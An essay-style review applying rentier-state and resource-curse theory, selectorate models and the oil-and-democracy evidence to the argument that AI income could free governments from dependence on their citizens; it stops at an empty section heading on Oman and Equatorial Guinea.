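# Resource-curse and rentier-state theory applied to an AI economy

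## Rentier states and the claim that AI could create more of them

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, such as oil income, rather than from taxing its people's work. Scholars of the Middle East developed the concept in the 1970s and 1980s to describe Iran and the Arab oil producers, and many political scientists have since argued that oil money frees rulers from having to answer to their citizens. Since 2023, several writers on artificial intelligence have similarly argued that if AI comes to do most of the work in an economy, governments could fund themselves from AI income and would need their citizens about as little as an oil monarchy does.

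### Rent and the rentier state

In economics, rent is income above what it costs to produce something, and it goes to whoever controls a scarce asset. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to get out of the ground and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. The owner of a poorer field may work just as hard and earn far less. Every economy contains some rent, but countries differ in how much of their income is rent and who receives it.

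Early in the twentieth century, economists used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments outside Europe. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, where he applied it to states that receive large rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, tightened the definition by requiring that rents predominate in the economy, that they come from abroad, that only a small part of the population be engaged in producing them, and that the government be their main recipient.

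Beblawi called the foreign origin of the rent crucial. Landlords who live on domestic rents depend on the farmers and workers who pay them, so the country must have a productive economy. Foreign money can keep a country going with hardly any productive economy. Beblawi also considered how many people take part in earning the rent. A country that lives off tourism earns foreign money from a gift of nature, but he did not count it as a rentier state as long as most people there help earn that money.

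The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all these conditions. By Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and employed 2 or 3 per cent of the workforce. Their rulers passed much of the money on. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from notable families at prices that had little to do with the market. Gulf governments later provided free or very cheap schooling and health care, and a government job for most citizens who wanted one. Beblawi's co-editor, Giacomo Luciani, called such states allocative rather than productive. Their citizens paid almost no tax and were, Beblawi wrote, "far less demanding in terms of political participation".

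That last claim draws on an older idea about taxes, which Moore (2004), in *Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries*, calls the fiscal contract, in which citizens who pay taxes gain a say in government in return. The model case is western Europe between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. Rulers at war needed money, but taking it by force worked badly because people resisted and the collectors kept much of what they took. Merchants were especially hard to coerce, since a London trader whom the king treated badly could move to Amsterdam. So rulers let the larger taxpayers share in decisions, and the taxpayers paid more willingly. The bargain also gave rulers a reason to want their taxpayers to prosper, because richer merchants paid more tax.

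Moore doubts that this account applies to many other countries. England already had a parliament open to merchants, and its military strength was in its navy, which the Crown could not easily use against the taxpayers who had funded it. The political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for their spending; heavy taxes there set off revolts, but these did not turn into pressure for democracy. Rentier-state theory reverses the fiscal contract, holding that people who pay no taxes get no say in government. If the contract was peculiar to a few trading states, low taxes explain less about the oil states.

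### Ross on how oil weakens democracy

The political resource curse is the claim that oil or mineral wealth makes a country less democratic than it would otherwise be. The claim came from Middle East studies, and Michael Ross, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested it on countries around the world. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) counts hundreds of academic studies of the subject since 2001. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds the evidence robust for only one mineral, petroleum.

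*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) set off this literature. It drew three possible mechanisms from earlier case studies, one of which Ross named the rentier effect. A government with oil money can tax people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little tax are less likely to hold it accountable. The government can also spend on patronage to reduce discontent, as Mexico's ruling party did during the oil boom of the 1970s. And it can prevent the formation of independent groups, such as business associations and civic clubs, that might later press for political rights. Scholars disagree about how deliberately governments suppress such groups. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s destroyed independent institutions on purpose, while Ruth First, writing on Libya, saw no consistent policy against a native business class, but thought the state's own ventures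 left that class little room.

Under Ross's repression effect, citizens of oil states may want democracy as much as anyone, but their governments can afford to repress them. When oil revenue surged in the Republic of Congo in the 1990s, the government built up its armed forces and trained a special presidential guard.

The modernization effect works through society rather than government action. According to the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, economic growth favours democracy when it brings more education, which makes people better at organising, and more specialised jobs, which give them skills that elites cannot easily do without. Growth from oil may bring neither. Inglehart argued that if wealth alone produced democracy, Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies. Ross regards the three effects as compatible, and all may operate in one country at once.

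A decade later, *The Oil Curse* (Ross, 2012) shifted the emphasis from oil to the kind of revenue it brings in. In a New York talk on the book, Ross asked the audience to imagine two countries with equal incomes and populations: Industria, which has only manufacturing, and Petrolia, which has only oil. Petrolia's revenue would differ from Industria's in four ways.

- **Scale.** Petrolia's government is much bigger. In a companion paper, Ross (2012), in *The Political Economy of Petroleum Wealth in Low-Income Countries*, puts the governments of oil producers at almost fifty per cent larger, relative to their economies, than those of other countries. Azerbaijan's public spending rose by 600 per cent between 2001 and 2009.
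- **Source.** The money comes from selling what lies under the ground, which the state owns, and not from taxes. Ross gives this as a main reason why so many oil producers are undemocratic. Size alone would not explain it, since many European democracies have bigger governments than the oil autocracies do.
- **Stability.** Oil prices swing unpredictably. Governments that expect the money to vanish plan for the short term, and half-finished projects are a common sight in oil states.
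- **Secrecy.** Governments can hide oil revenue inside national oil companies. About half of Azerbaijan's public spending went through the state company SOCAR, Ross told his audience, and outsiders could not see where it went.

These properties depend on who owns the oil. Ross points out that until the 1970s, oil producers were no less democratic than other countries. He attributes much of the change to the wave of nationalisations that moved oil income from companies such as Shell and Exxon to governments.

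### From oil to AI

Other writers have applied the theory to AI, not Ross or Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, two political scientists whose models of how leaders survive in office also cover oil. The argument below combines points from several of these writers.

1. AI replaces labour. It becomes cheaper and better than people at most jobs, and firms that go on employing people lose out to firms that do not.
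2. Income moves to the owners of AI. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, while profits grow for AI companies and for those who own the chips, energy and land that AI needs.
3. The state's revenue follows. Governments collect less from workers and live increasingly on what they can take from AI companies.
4. Rulers gain less from schools, health and courts. Spending on these used to come back as tax, because it made people more productive.
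5. Citizens lose bargaining power. Rulers no longer need their work or their taxes, and so have less reason to give way to them.

An early version of the claim came from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, in a short open letter called *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. Ng described a ruler who hires foreign contractors to extract oil, sells it, and uses the proceeds to hire security forces. Most of the population adds little to this business, so the ruler has little incentive to look after their education, safety or civil rights. Ng worried that AI could do the same to other populations within a few decades, above all in less democratic countries. In his version, rulers lose interest in people because their work loses its economic value, and taxes play no part. His remedy was to make AI tools cheap and train as many people as possible to use them. That helps only as long as a person working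 with AI produces more than the AI alone.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They write that most governments today rely heavily on their citizens for tax revenue and therefore have to nurture a skilled and inventive population. If AI systems did a large part of the work, they would also generate a large part of the revenue, and the state would come to rely on AI profits instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to weaken one of the main drivers of democracy, and they cite rentier states as the existing example.

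They also see a trap in the obvious remedy. If the government taxes AI companies and pays the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people are better off. But, much like Kuwaitis in Beblawi's day, they depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them.

Drago and Laine (2025) give the fullest statement of the claim in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. The title refers to their argument that powerful actors with labour-replacing AI lose their incentive to invest in people. They start with a company in 2030, whose chief executive can buy an AI system that outperforms any junior employee for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. The company first stops hiring beginners, then lays off junior staff, and over successive generations of AI replaces more senior employees, up to senior management. Drago and Laine grant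 that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow this, but they expect competition to push most firms the same way.

In their account, powerful actors look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. They argue that AI removes the first reason and weakens the second. They apply this to companies as well as states, since good salaries and generous parental leave exist largely because firms compete for staff. They are not reassured by the idea that people will always prefer humans in some jobs, such as teaching, because the incentive to fund schools would disappear even though demand for teachers may well survive.

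Drago and Laine write that the resource curse has arrived when ordinary countries' accounts start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia, where oil provides about 30 per cent and 75 per cent of state revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. But Drago and Laine also cite Norway as a country that escaped the curse, so a high share of such revenue is at most a warning sign.

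They expect the effect to be stronger than oil's, partly because AI does not run out. Oil states have a reason to educate their people and build other industries before the oil is gone, as Saudi Arabia is attempting with Vision 2030. A state funded by AI would have much less reason to do so. This permanence might also do some good. Ross blames unstable revenue for much of the waste in oil states, and a government with a steady income from AI would find it easier to plan. Unlike oil, AI also keeps improving, so jobs that look safe from one generation of AI may be lost to the next.

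The remaining reason is that AI needs fewer people to run it, which is where it differs most from oil. The ruler of an oil state still employs engineers, officials and soldiers, and has to keep them content. Drago and Laine expect AI and robotics to replace people in the economy, the bureaucracy and the army.

### What comes from oil research and what is new

Studies of oil provide no evidence on whether AI will replace labour, or whether income would then move to AI's owners, because oil never put most of a country out of work. Oil states also started with a source of revenue separate from the ordinary economy, whereas the AI argument concerns a state that already funds itself through taxes and then loses its tax base.

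Support for these early steps has to come from labour economics, where it is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through every earlier wave of automation. They expect AI to break the pattern because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. Drago and Laine rely on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages collapse as the last tasks are automated. In another of these simulations, AI remains unable to do some tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

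Evidence from oil states only partly supports the claim that the state's revenue will come from AI. It shows that a government can live on a concentrated source of income that few people produce, but not that it can capture AI profits, which belong to private companies. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, points out that such companies can move their intangible assets to low-tax countries. A government that loses its workers' taxes and gains no rent to replace them would be poor rather than independent of its citizens.

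The loss of bargaining power has the most oil research behind it, since Ross's rentier and repression effects both describe rulers who can ignore or silence demands. But Ross's modernization effect concerns countries where an educated, specialised workforce never developed. The United States and Europe already have one, and AI would have to take away bargaining power that these workers have held for generations, which oil has not done in any comparable country.

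The claim about soldiers is new as well. Ross compared Algeria with Tunisia during the 2011 uprisings. Oil-rich Algeria spent about three times as much per person on its military, and its army stayed loyal, while Tunisian officers sided with the protesters. Oil money bought the loyalty of people who could still have refused orders. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with automated security forces, which would contain far fewer people able to refuse.

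The idea that rulers will stop investing in schools and health has the least settled support in oil research. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and blame the resource curse. This is badly wrong for Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, according to figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that Drago and Laine themselves quote. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, but its infant mortality was still 109 in 2010.

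Beblawi's rentier state, like Oman, gives its citizens clinics and jobs in place of a vote. The intelligence curse resembles Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle keeps the money. Drago and Laine accept Eibl and Hertog's explanation that rulers who feared revolt, as in several Gulf monarchies, built welfare states to prevent it. They doubt that this would protect anyone under advanced AI, because a ruler could withdraw the benefits, and because surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. Their expectation that rulers would neglect citizens therefore draws less on rentier-state theory, despite the shared vocabulary, than on formal models in which a ruler spends only enough to keep essential supporters.

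## What models of political survival predict

Selectorate theory explains what governments do in terms of whose support a leader needs to stay in office. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith retold it for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011). The theory assumes that leaders want above all to keep power, and then to control as much money as possible. They spend on other people only as much as those aims require.

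### Winning coalitions and loyalty

The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the group within S whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Where voters elect a president directly, S is roughly all adults and W is half of them. In a British-style parliament, W can be a quarter of S, because a prime minister needs half the voters in half the districts. In a military junta, W may be a few hundred officers.

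Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, which go only to those supporters, or with public goods, such as national defence and clean air, which benefit everyone. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend. Divided among 1,000 supporters, it comes to $1 million each, but among 10 million it comes to only $100 each. If the same money would build roads worth $300 to every resident, a ruler with 10 million supporters should build the roads, while a ruler with 1,000 should hand out the cash. On this account, democracies provide more public goods because their leaders have too many supporters to win over with private goods.

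The ratio W/S determines how loyal a leader's supporters are. A challenger can promise them a great deal, but everyone knows that once in office he will want to replace some of them with people he prefers. Each member of the selectorate therefore has about a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition.

Suppose the ruler with $1 billion and 1,000 supporters provides no public goods, and supporters value money a year away at 90 per cent of money now. A challenger could offer them the whole budget, $1 million each, in the first year. If the selectorate has a million members, a defector has only a one in 1,000 chance of keeping his place in the new coalition after that. In the model, the ruler can then keep his supporters loyal for about $100,000 a year each, which leaves $900 million for himself. If he must choose his supporters from 2,000 officers, a defector has an even chance of keeping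 his place, and the ruler must pay each supporter about $182,000 a year. Rulers therefore do best with a small coalition and a large selectorate, as in one-party states where everyone votes but the ruler needs the support of only a few people to stay in power.

New rulers are less secure, because their supporters do not yet know which of them will stay in the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that the risk of removal for a leader with a small coalition falls by more than five-sixths between the first month in office and the fifth year, while the risk for a leader with a large coalition hardly falls.

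### Free resources and the threat of revolt

In the 2003 version of the theory, people outside the selectorate could do nothing to a ruler except work less when taxes were too high. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, added the possibility of revolt. In their model, government revenue is

R + t × N × f(g)

where R is revenue from free resources such as oil or foreign aid, t is the tax rate, N is the number of taxpayers, and f(g) is what each of them produces when the government provides an amount g of public goods. Public goods therefore pay back part of their cost in tax.

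But some public goods make revolt easier. People use freedom of speech, the press and assembly to do business, and they can use the same freedoms to organise against the government. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these freedoms coordination goods. In the model, people rebel when they expect to gain more, allowing for the chance of failure, than they would lose by rebelling.

A ruler threatened by revolt can provide more public goods, so that people have less to gain from a new government, or suppress coordination goods, so that a revolt would probably fail. In one simulation, revolt is a danger only when the winning coalition has between 39 and 662 members. Below that range people are too poorly organised to rebel, and above it they are too content. Within the range, the ruler prefers suppression if the coalition has fewer than about 494 members and more public goods if it is larger.

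Free resources favour repression because they reduce the revenue a ruler loses by using it. Suppose two states each collect $100 billion a year, and repression halves the revenue from people's work. A state that draws 80 per cent of its income from labour loses $40 billion, or 40 per cent of its budget. One that draws 20 per cent from labour and the rest from oil loses $10 billion, or 10 per cent. If better public services would calm the protesters for $25 billion, they would cost less than repression in the first state but more in the second, where the ruler would do better to send in the police.

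Free resources also give people more reason to rebel, because a small coalition keeps most of the oil money for itself, whereas a democratic government would spend much of it on everyone. A larger R increases both the motive for revolt and the ruler's means of stopping it.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on more than 100 countries, measuring the threat of revolt by whether riots, strikes and similar events had increased over five years. Where the threat was growing and the coalition was at its smallest, oil or aid worth 10 per cent of GDP reduced coordination goods by about a fifth of a standard deviation over the next five years. It had no significant effect on these goods where the coalition was large. The effect on political institutions was weaker. In small-coalition countries, the same amount of oil reduced coalition size by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

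The effect on rulers' survival looks larger but depends on the measure. In *Leader Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that extra non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of GDP roughly halves the risk of removal for leaders with small coalitions. For oil alone the reduction is about 20 per cent, and when they include both oil and aid, neither estimate is statistically significant. They also cite Nicolas van de Walle, a scholar of African politics, who contrasts Benin and Zambia, which democratised after international lenders withdrew support during a crisis, with Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, where French money helped the governments survive without reform.

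### Doubts about the theory

The statistics in the 2003 book have not held up well. Its measure of coalition size (W) correlates strongly with ordinary measures of democracy, at about 0.8, so the authors had to show that W mattered separately. To do this, they first removed from the democracy score everything that W could predict. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that this procedure attributes to W everything the two measures share, exactly as leaving democracy out of the analysis would.

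When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy properly, 33 of the 70 published results either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years of life expectancy was more than four times too high. The estimated effect of a large coalition on government spending changed from positive to negative.

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues admitted the error and presented new tests that they said supported the theory, according to *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (Gallagher and Hanson 2013). Gallagher and Hanson were not persuaded, because W was still measured so crudely. It takes only five values, based on factors such as whether the regime is military and whether parties compete. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, later built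 a finer measure from the V-Dem project's data on political institutions and compared it with eight common indicators of regime type. The new measure addresses the crudeness, but it is still hard to separate the size of a coalition from the elections and political rights that usually come with a large one.

This criticism applies less to the results on free resources. In the 2008 paper, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith repeated their tests with a standard democracy score in place of W, and oil again reduced coordination goods in undemocratic countries but not in democratic ones. So there is some evidence that oil does more political harm in autocracies, whether or not coalition size is the reason.

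Gallagher and Hanson also object to the model itself, which treats all public goods as a single quantity, g, so a ruler who provides more clinics must also allow more press freedom. China and Vietnam have combined repression with rapid growth and large reductions in poverty, which the model rules out. The theory implies that Communist countries should all resemble North Korea. It also assumes that all members of the selectorate want the same things, although a small coalition may well want economic development. In a later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, they call selectorate theory "a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule".

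One account of political survival treats an autocrat as mixing rewards and repression according to what each costs. It gives some support to the worry that AI could lead rulers to provide less for their people. If surveillance and automated police make repression cheaper, rulers have reason to use more of it and spend less on rewards, whatever the size of their coalitions.

### Would AI revenue shrink the coalition?

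Revenue alone does not change the size of the winning coalition (W) in a democracy. If AI tripled a government's income and no one changed the electoral rules, the prime minister would still need millions of votes, and public goods would still be the cheapest way to win them. Voters want clinics, so the government would have a reason to fund them even if healthier workers added nothing to its revenue. The argument that rulers will neglect people who bring in no tax therefore applies most directly to rulers who already depend on few supporters.

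Democratic leaders, however, would gain more from changing the rules. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write that when free revenue is large, "incumbents have huge incentives to try to engineer a small coalition system". Objections from their own supporters usually stop them. Even people who would profit from a smaller coalition cannot be sure of remaining in it, so a purge has to come as a surprise. In July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called a meeting of leading officials and read out the names of 68 alleged plotters. Guards escorted them out, those still in the room cheered, and the regime later executed 22 of the 68.

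No one can do this to an electorate of millions. An elected leader would have to rig or cancel elections and then survive the reaction, so much depends on whether mass protest still works. The finding that free resources do little harm in democracies is only partly reassuring, because it comes from countries where governments still needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, argues that AI and humanoid robots could end all of these needs together. A country's output and military strength would no longer depend on the size of its population. Its elites would then have an incentive to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic. His argument explains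 why elites might want to undo these reforms, but an elected government would still need voters to accept the change.

If automated force makes revolt hopeless, as Drago and Laine expect, the chance of a successful revolt in the formal model falls close to zero, however free people are to organise. The ruler then has no need to buy off the public or censor it. His spending on the public would depend only on how many supporters he needs and how much public goods add to his revenue, and they add very little if AI does most of the work.

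In an existing autocracy, automation could also shrink the coalition without any change in the rules. A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines no longer has to pay for the loyalty of their officers, though he may come to depend on the engineers who can switch the machines off. In a later test of the extended theory, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2023) find that governments tend to broaden their coalitions when leaders mainly fear a mass uprising and to narrow them when they mainly fear a coup. Reliable automated forces would remove much of the fear of an uprising, which would give leaders less reason to democratise.

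How much this matters depends on whether fear of revolt produced democracy. Von Knebel (2026) reviews the historical explanations in *Tearing at the Seams?* and doubts that this fear was the main cause. Countries with many armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. But privately owned guns are a poor measure of the threat of revolt, since strikes and mass demonstrations can also bring down a government. Von Knebel also cites research indicating that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to prevent unrest.

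He gives more weight to war. Governments needed large armies of willing citizens, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. On this view, automation threatens democracy even if governments never use drones against their own people, because states would no longer need soldiers or have to offer them political rights in return for service. Existing democracies might survive that change, since many have already gone without conscription for decades.

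Automated weapons may not stay in the hands of governments. Von Knebel considers a future in which armed groups can easily obtain autonomous drones. Rulers would then have reason to fear revolt again, but many people would have access to dangerous weapons. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AGI could produce either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses surveillance to control its people, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its authority because private groups with AGI have become too powerful for it to govern.

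Automated police and armies could therefore make it much easier for a leader to hold on to power after ending free elections. But an elected leader would first have to get sole command of them. Until then, the leader would still need officers, officials and judges, who could refuse to cooperate, and legislators could keep control of the machines divided. The theory does little to explain how a leader would get sole command, because it describes the winning coalition only by its size, W, and does not include courts or chains of command.

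### When rents help democracy

In *Crude Democracy* (2008), the political scientist Thad Dunning agreed with more pessimistic models that oil can strengthen autocrats, but argued that it can also protect democracy by making the rich less afraid of it. In an unequal country, the poor majority can vote to tax the rich, who may support a coup to prevent this. If the state has oil money, it can pay for schools and hospitals without taxing the rich so heavily.

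Suppose, again with invented figures, that voters want $50 billion of public spending. Without oil, the rich pay for all of it. With $40 billion of oil revenue, they pay only $10 billion and have much less reason to back a military coup. But the oil also makes a coup more tempting, because whoever seized the government would control that $40 billion. Dunning argues that the protective effect is more likely to be stronger where wealth outside the oil sector is very unequal, because the rich then have most to fear from taxation, and that the temptation is more likely to be stronger where oil dominates the whole economy.

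His main example is Venezuela, which stayed democratic after 1958 while the military took power in much of South America. Oil revenue paid for public spending and kept taxes on the wealthy low. When that revenue fell in the 1980s and 1990s, conflict returned over who should pay, and the party system collapsed.

Dunning's protective effect depends on the rents going to the state. If the $40 billion of rent belongs to the owners of AI companies instead, the government still needs $50 billion, and those owners are the obvious ones to tax. AI rents would then give some of the richest people in the country more reason to fear democracy. Von Knebel expects rising inequality to have this effect, drawing on the political scientist Carles Boix. Boix argued that elites accept democracy more readily when they have less to lose from redistribution.

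Boix also argued that elites fear democracy less when they can move their wealth abroad, because governments then hesitate to tax it heavily. Von Knebel suspects that AI wealth could resemble oil, which owners cannot move. Owners may be unable to move data centres, but those who can move their profits to low-tax countries have less reason to attack democracy.

AI companies may also have other ways to resist taxation. Carvalho warns that if a few companies came to control AI systems on which whole economies depended, they could withdraw those systems from a country, in effect calling a national strike. A government that managed to tax these companies anyway, or owned a large share of them, could use the revenue to lower taxes on landowners and manufacturers, much as Venezuela's government did with oil revenue, and shift the burden to AI's owners.

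## What the record of oil states shows

The statistical argument over oil and democracy began with Ross's 2001 article, which compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each state from 0 to 10 for democracy and measured its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He found that big exporters scored lower five years later than expected from their income, religion and past record. He estimated that being as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 lowered a state's score by 1.5 points.

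Oil did much less harm in richer countries. In Ross's model, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person is $800, and by 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Exports of food and other crops did no harm, which fits rentier-state theory, since farming yields little rent and employs many people.

Ross also tried to find out how oil does its damage. When he controlled for how far governments relied on ordinary taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 per cent. In separate tests, government consumption accounted for 7 per cent of the effect and military spending for 6 per cent. These tests were crude, and they left most of the effect unexplained. Writers on AI who base their case on lost taxes are relying on a mechanism that explained about a sixth of oil's effect in Ross's data.

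In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross dated the harm from oil to about 1980. Developing countries without oil had become more democratic since then, but the oil states mostly had not, and by the time he wrote they were 50 per cent more likely than other states to be autocracies.

### Comparing countries and following them over time

Comparing countries makes it hard to separate the effect of oil from the effect of history. Saudi Arabia has more oil and less democracy than Denmark, but something in its very different history might have kept it autocratic even without oil. Ross could control for income and religion, but not for every difference between countries. He reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that controls for each country's permanent traits.

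In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time. For example, they compared Venezuela in years of high oil income with Venezuela in years of low oil income. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight showed the pattern the theory predicts, with democracy falling as resource income rose. In 19, the two rose and fell together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a wider test of 163 countries, higher oil income went with slightly higher democracy scores. Haber and Menaldo concluded that resource wealth does not generally make countries more authoritarian and may even help democracy.

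Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that a study of oil states alone has no control group. Suppose two groups of autocracies both score 30 out of 100 for democracy in 1975, and only one group has oil. By 2005 the group without oil has reached 60 and the oil group has reached 40. The theory is about the 20-point gap between them, but someone who looked only at the oil states would see democracy rise by 10 points as oil money came in, and might conclude that oil did no harm.

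The 34 oil states on Haber and Menaldo's list became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the rest of the world democratized more, and the gap between the two groups widened from about 1980.

The two methods can give different results even when both calculations are correct. Following one country shows whether democracy declined there as oil income grew, but not whether the country would have become a democracy if it had never found oil. Comparing it with other countries gives some evidence on that question, but the gap in democracy could be due to oil or to some older difference between the countries. An older difference would not easily explain why the gap grew when it did.

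### What changed in the 1970s

Haber and Menaldo's test on 163 countries included plenty of states without oil, so the missing control group does not explain its result. Andersen and Ross instead attribute the result to the period the test covers. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) until Mexico did in 1918, and only four did so in 1949. Even then, foreign companies kept most of the rent. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that expropriations raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. A study that starts in 1800 therefore includes about 175 years in which rulers typically did not have the oil money and about 30 in which they did.

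Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate, 1.74 and 1.67 per cent a year respectively. From 1981 to 2002, the rate for countries without oil rose to 3.70 per cent, while the rate for oil producers fell to 1.56 per cent. Among larger producers, with more than $500 of oil per person, it was 0.74 per cent. Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's model but let the effect of oil change around 1980. The effect turned negative, and it was statistically significant when the change was set at 1982 or later.

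The effect is modest and depends on which year is chosen as the turning point. In Andersen and Ross's preferred version of the model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the turning point is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. They calculate that oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984. They think the model understates the harm because it combines autocracies and democracies, while other studies find that oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on democracies.

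They also admit they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause, because there are no reliable data on when each government took control. Oil prices rose steeply in the same decade and would have enriched many of these governments anyway. But *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (Lall 2017), which used statistical methods to fill gaps in the data, also found a negative effect only after the nationalisations.

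This result complicates the comparison with AI because it ties the harm to the state receiving the rents, and AI companies are mostly privately owned.

### The Gulf monarchies

Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that oil has a general effect on regime type. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. In Africa, most made some progress toward democracy, then stalled or went backwards. In Southeast Asia, some became democracies and others remained dictatorships. Smith and Waldner attribute these differences to political institutions and the groups on which each regime depended, neither of which oil fully determines.

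Smith and Waldner argue that any political resource curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there survivorship bias distorts the evidence, because the data include only places that became countries. If oil helped a few tiny sheikhdoms survive as independent states, while larger neighbours absorbed similar sheikhdoms without oil, then the data will include several small, rich monarchies and none of the poor ones they should be compared with. Oil will seem to have made these states autocratic when its effect was to keep them independent. After correcting for this bias, they find no evidence of a political resource curse, and some evidence that oil has helped new democracies last.

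Ross's 2001 results give this some support. When he controlled for whether a country was on the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated harm from oil fell by about 60 per cent, although it remained statistically significant. The peninsula was also an unusual place to develop a general theory. Unlike the countries now building advanced AI, it had no peasantry or class of large landlords, and little in the way of a state before the middle of the twentieth century.

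Smith and Waldner also think that better measures of oil wealth have made much of the earliest research invalid. Ross's 2001 study, for example, used oil exports as a share of GDP. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil, but one has a $20 billion economy and the other a $200 billion economy, the first looks ten times as oil-rich. Since poor countries are less often democratic for many reasons, this measure can make oil look more harmful to democracy than it is. Later studies mostly use the value of oil produced per person. Researchers also disagree about what the curse is. Some mean that countries become less democratic, others that existing autocracies last longer, and evidence for one claim does not establish the other.

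### When the oil runs down

If oil money props up autocrats, losing it should weaken them. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, a Center for Global Development working paper, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. They tracked each country's score on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy from ten years before the peak to twenty years after it.

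Before the peak, these countries' scores moved in line with those of the other oil producers in the sample. Afterwards they pulled ahead, and after 15 years they were about 9 points out of 100 higher, relative to the trend. Among countries that peaked after 1980, the gain was about 13 points, roughly the gap between Denmark's and Chile's scores in 2019. For the larger producers it was about 20 points, but that estimate is based on only six countries.

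Other changes fit the theory. Ten years after the peak, government revenue had fallen by about 10 per cent of GDP. Pro-democracy protests grew and elections became more competitive, and governments did not respond with more violence, either because they did not want to or because they could no longer afford to.

These gains are relative, so a country could register one by sliding back less than the others. War or a coup near the peak year could also produce a misleading result. Andersen and colleagues identified 13 countries with such events, and the main finding held when they excluded them all. It also hardly changed when they excluded nine countries with extreme scores, including Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which is evidence against the view that the curse exists only in the Gulf.

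The study is the most encouraging in this literature because it suggests the damage can be undone. But oil producers remained much less democratic than other countries after their peak. The improvement came because the oil money ran short, which would not happen to a government whose income from AI kept growing.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

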